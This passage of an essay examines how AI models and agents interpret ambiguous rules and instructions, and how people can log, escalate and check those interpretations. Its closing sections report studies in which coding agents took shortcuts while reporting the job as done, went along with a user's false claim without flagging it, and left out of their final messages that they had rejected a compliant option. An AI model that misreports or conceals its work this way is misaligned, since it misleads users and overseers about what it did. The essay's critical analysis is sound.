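Rewriting nearly eliminated the disagreement, but some of the revised rules have different requirements from the originals. The disagreement over the bicycle answer arose because the original rule required opposing torture, and it is debatable whether the answer does. The revised rule requires only that an answer not promote torture, so the bicycle answer clearly passes. The paper acknowledges a change in meaning here, although its discussion swaps the old and new wordings. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial shift in meaning.

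A low score also doesn't show that a rule is good. A rule that every response passes would get a perfect score of zero while providing no guidance. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with what the rule's author intended.

### When agreement is the problem

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* objects that He and colleagues treat disagreement as noise. The paper argues that if the judges disagree about what benefits humanity in 85% of cases, the rule is leaving a moral choice to whoever applies it, and reasonable people differ on that choice. It would be more worrying if five models all gave the same answer, because it would then look as if only one answer existed.

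More broadly, the paper warns that ambiguity collapse, in which a model settles on one reading of a term, bypasses the ways people would normally argue about its meaning. The paper groups the risks into three levels.

People who get a ready answer from an AI system lose a reason to think the question through, and the power to fix a meaning moves from judges or teachers, who have to justify themselves, to the companies that build the models. In a US insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". It answered yes, although other prompts produced the opposite answer. Asking the question this way assumes it has one correct answer.

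The second level is the output. After a new law prohibited library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its collection for them. The Bible is a borderline case, but a bare yes or no hides that. A bare answer also makes a value judgement look like a statement of fact, as when a manager asks which applicant is the most "qualified" and gets only a name.

The third level concerns society as a whole. When many people use a few similar models, one reading can become standard, and later datasets and documents repeat it. Vague wording also lets people cooperate without agreeing on everything. For example, diplomats may leave a clause open so that both sides can sign, and a model that spells out the clause can break the agreement.

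The argument is conceptual, and its examples show that these things can happen but not how often. The paper also accepts that models frequently have to pick one interpretation to be useful. The argument matters less for some gaps than for others. The shop owner knows which customers she meant, so her instruction has a right answer, and the model can find it by asking her. Nobody has the same knowledge of what "humanity's benefit" means, so the sensible response is to show the person the competing readings, or to let someone accountable choose and publish the choice.

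### How far the comparison with statutes holds

A legislature can't tell a developer what it meant by "month", and its several hundred members may never have agreed on an answer. The shop owner, by contrast, can answer an agent's question in two minutes. If the agent sorts her files in the wrong order, she can tell it to sort them again, whereas Mara may need an appeal to get her missed payment back. Assistants are also useful largely because they fill gaps. Someone who asks for a simple website would rather the assistant guess sensibly about fonts and margins than ask forty questions.

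Because of these differences, the legal comparison is a poor guide to most everyday requests, but it is a much better guide to standing instructions. Suppose a retailer tells its customer-service agent to refund anyone whose parcel is "very late". For each parcel, the agent has a one in twenty chance of misreading the instruction, and a misreading loses the customer ten minutes. The expected loss for a single parcel is half a minute, which doesn't justify a two-minute question. Over 10,000 parcels it is 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, and the retailer would need to answer the question only once. The customers also can't see the instruction or say what "very late" should mean. Apart from its source, the instruction is a rule, like the prompt used to choose contracts for cancellation at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

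AI systems, like programmers who turn rules into code, can leave their interpretive choices unrecorded. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) considers a request to make a database query "fast". A colleague would probably ask how fast and under what workload, but a coding agent may assume an answer and return code that appears to work. Once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions were the developer's and which were the agent's. Someone who later finds a two-second limit in the code may not be able to tell where it came from, just as someone who finds "30 days" in a benefits program may not.

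Authority can also be unclear. The company that trained the model, the retailer that deploys it and the customer who talks to it all give it instructions. OpenAI ranks these instructions by whose takes priority in a conflict, but the ranking doesn't specify what the retailer meant by "very late" or whether the model may decide that without asking.

### Which practices carry over

An agent doing a one-off task can keep a very short interpretation log. For the shop, two lines at the end of the report would be enough to explain that the agent counted only invoices more than a month overdue and left out 25 customers who would qualify on another reading. A standing instruction should have a full entry naming the person who approved the reading. The retailer can then answer the same questions about visibility as an agency can, including whether a customer can find out what "very late" means and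 object to it.

Escalation thresholds work best if they depend on the action rather than on how uncertain the agent is. Ji and colleagues recommend requiring confirmation for broad or irreversible actions and, for the riskiest, having the operating system block them until someone approves. The shop's email program could hold any batch of more than twenty messages and show the owner how many people will receive it. If she expects about 40 and sees 65, she will discover the second reading of her instruction even though the agent never detected it. The limit has to be high enough that she doesn't see the notice every day.

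Tests on disputed cases can be used with AI agents almost unchanged. A company can give an agent the same task twice, once complete and once with a detail removed, then count the gaps it misses and the needless questions it asks. For written policies, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a content-moderation process presented by Dave Wilner. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of one policy, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy. Like comparing several models' encodings of a law, this can reveal an ambiguity that no model noticed, but it misses the ambiguity if every version produces the same reading.

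### Whether to believe the agent's own account

All of this is easier if the agent can accurately report what it did and why. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared what coding agents changed on disk with what they told the user. Few took a shortcut and then reported the job as done, and most of the 14 set-ups never did so in 12 runs. They differed much more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. OpenAI's Codex went along with the claim without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never did. These samples are small, but they suggest that an agent can report its work accurately and still not tell the user what they most need to know.

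An agent also can't disclose a choice it didn't notice, and asking it to check its own work may not help. In *Built on Broken Assumptions*, agents that reviewed code could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider an option that meets a requirement, then choose one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. The rejected option sometimes appears in the agent's working notes but not in its final message, so a reviewer who reads only the message may never learn that the agent considered it.

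The owner can rely on the email program's record of who received a reminder. The agent's explanation of its choices is harder to confirm, but she can test it. If the agent says it left out 25 customers because their invoices weren't due, she can copy the accounts, change those invoices in the copy to two months overdue, and have the agent draft the reminders again from the copy without sending them. If the 25 are still missing, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.
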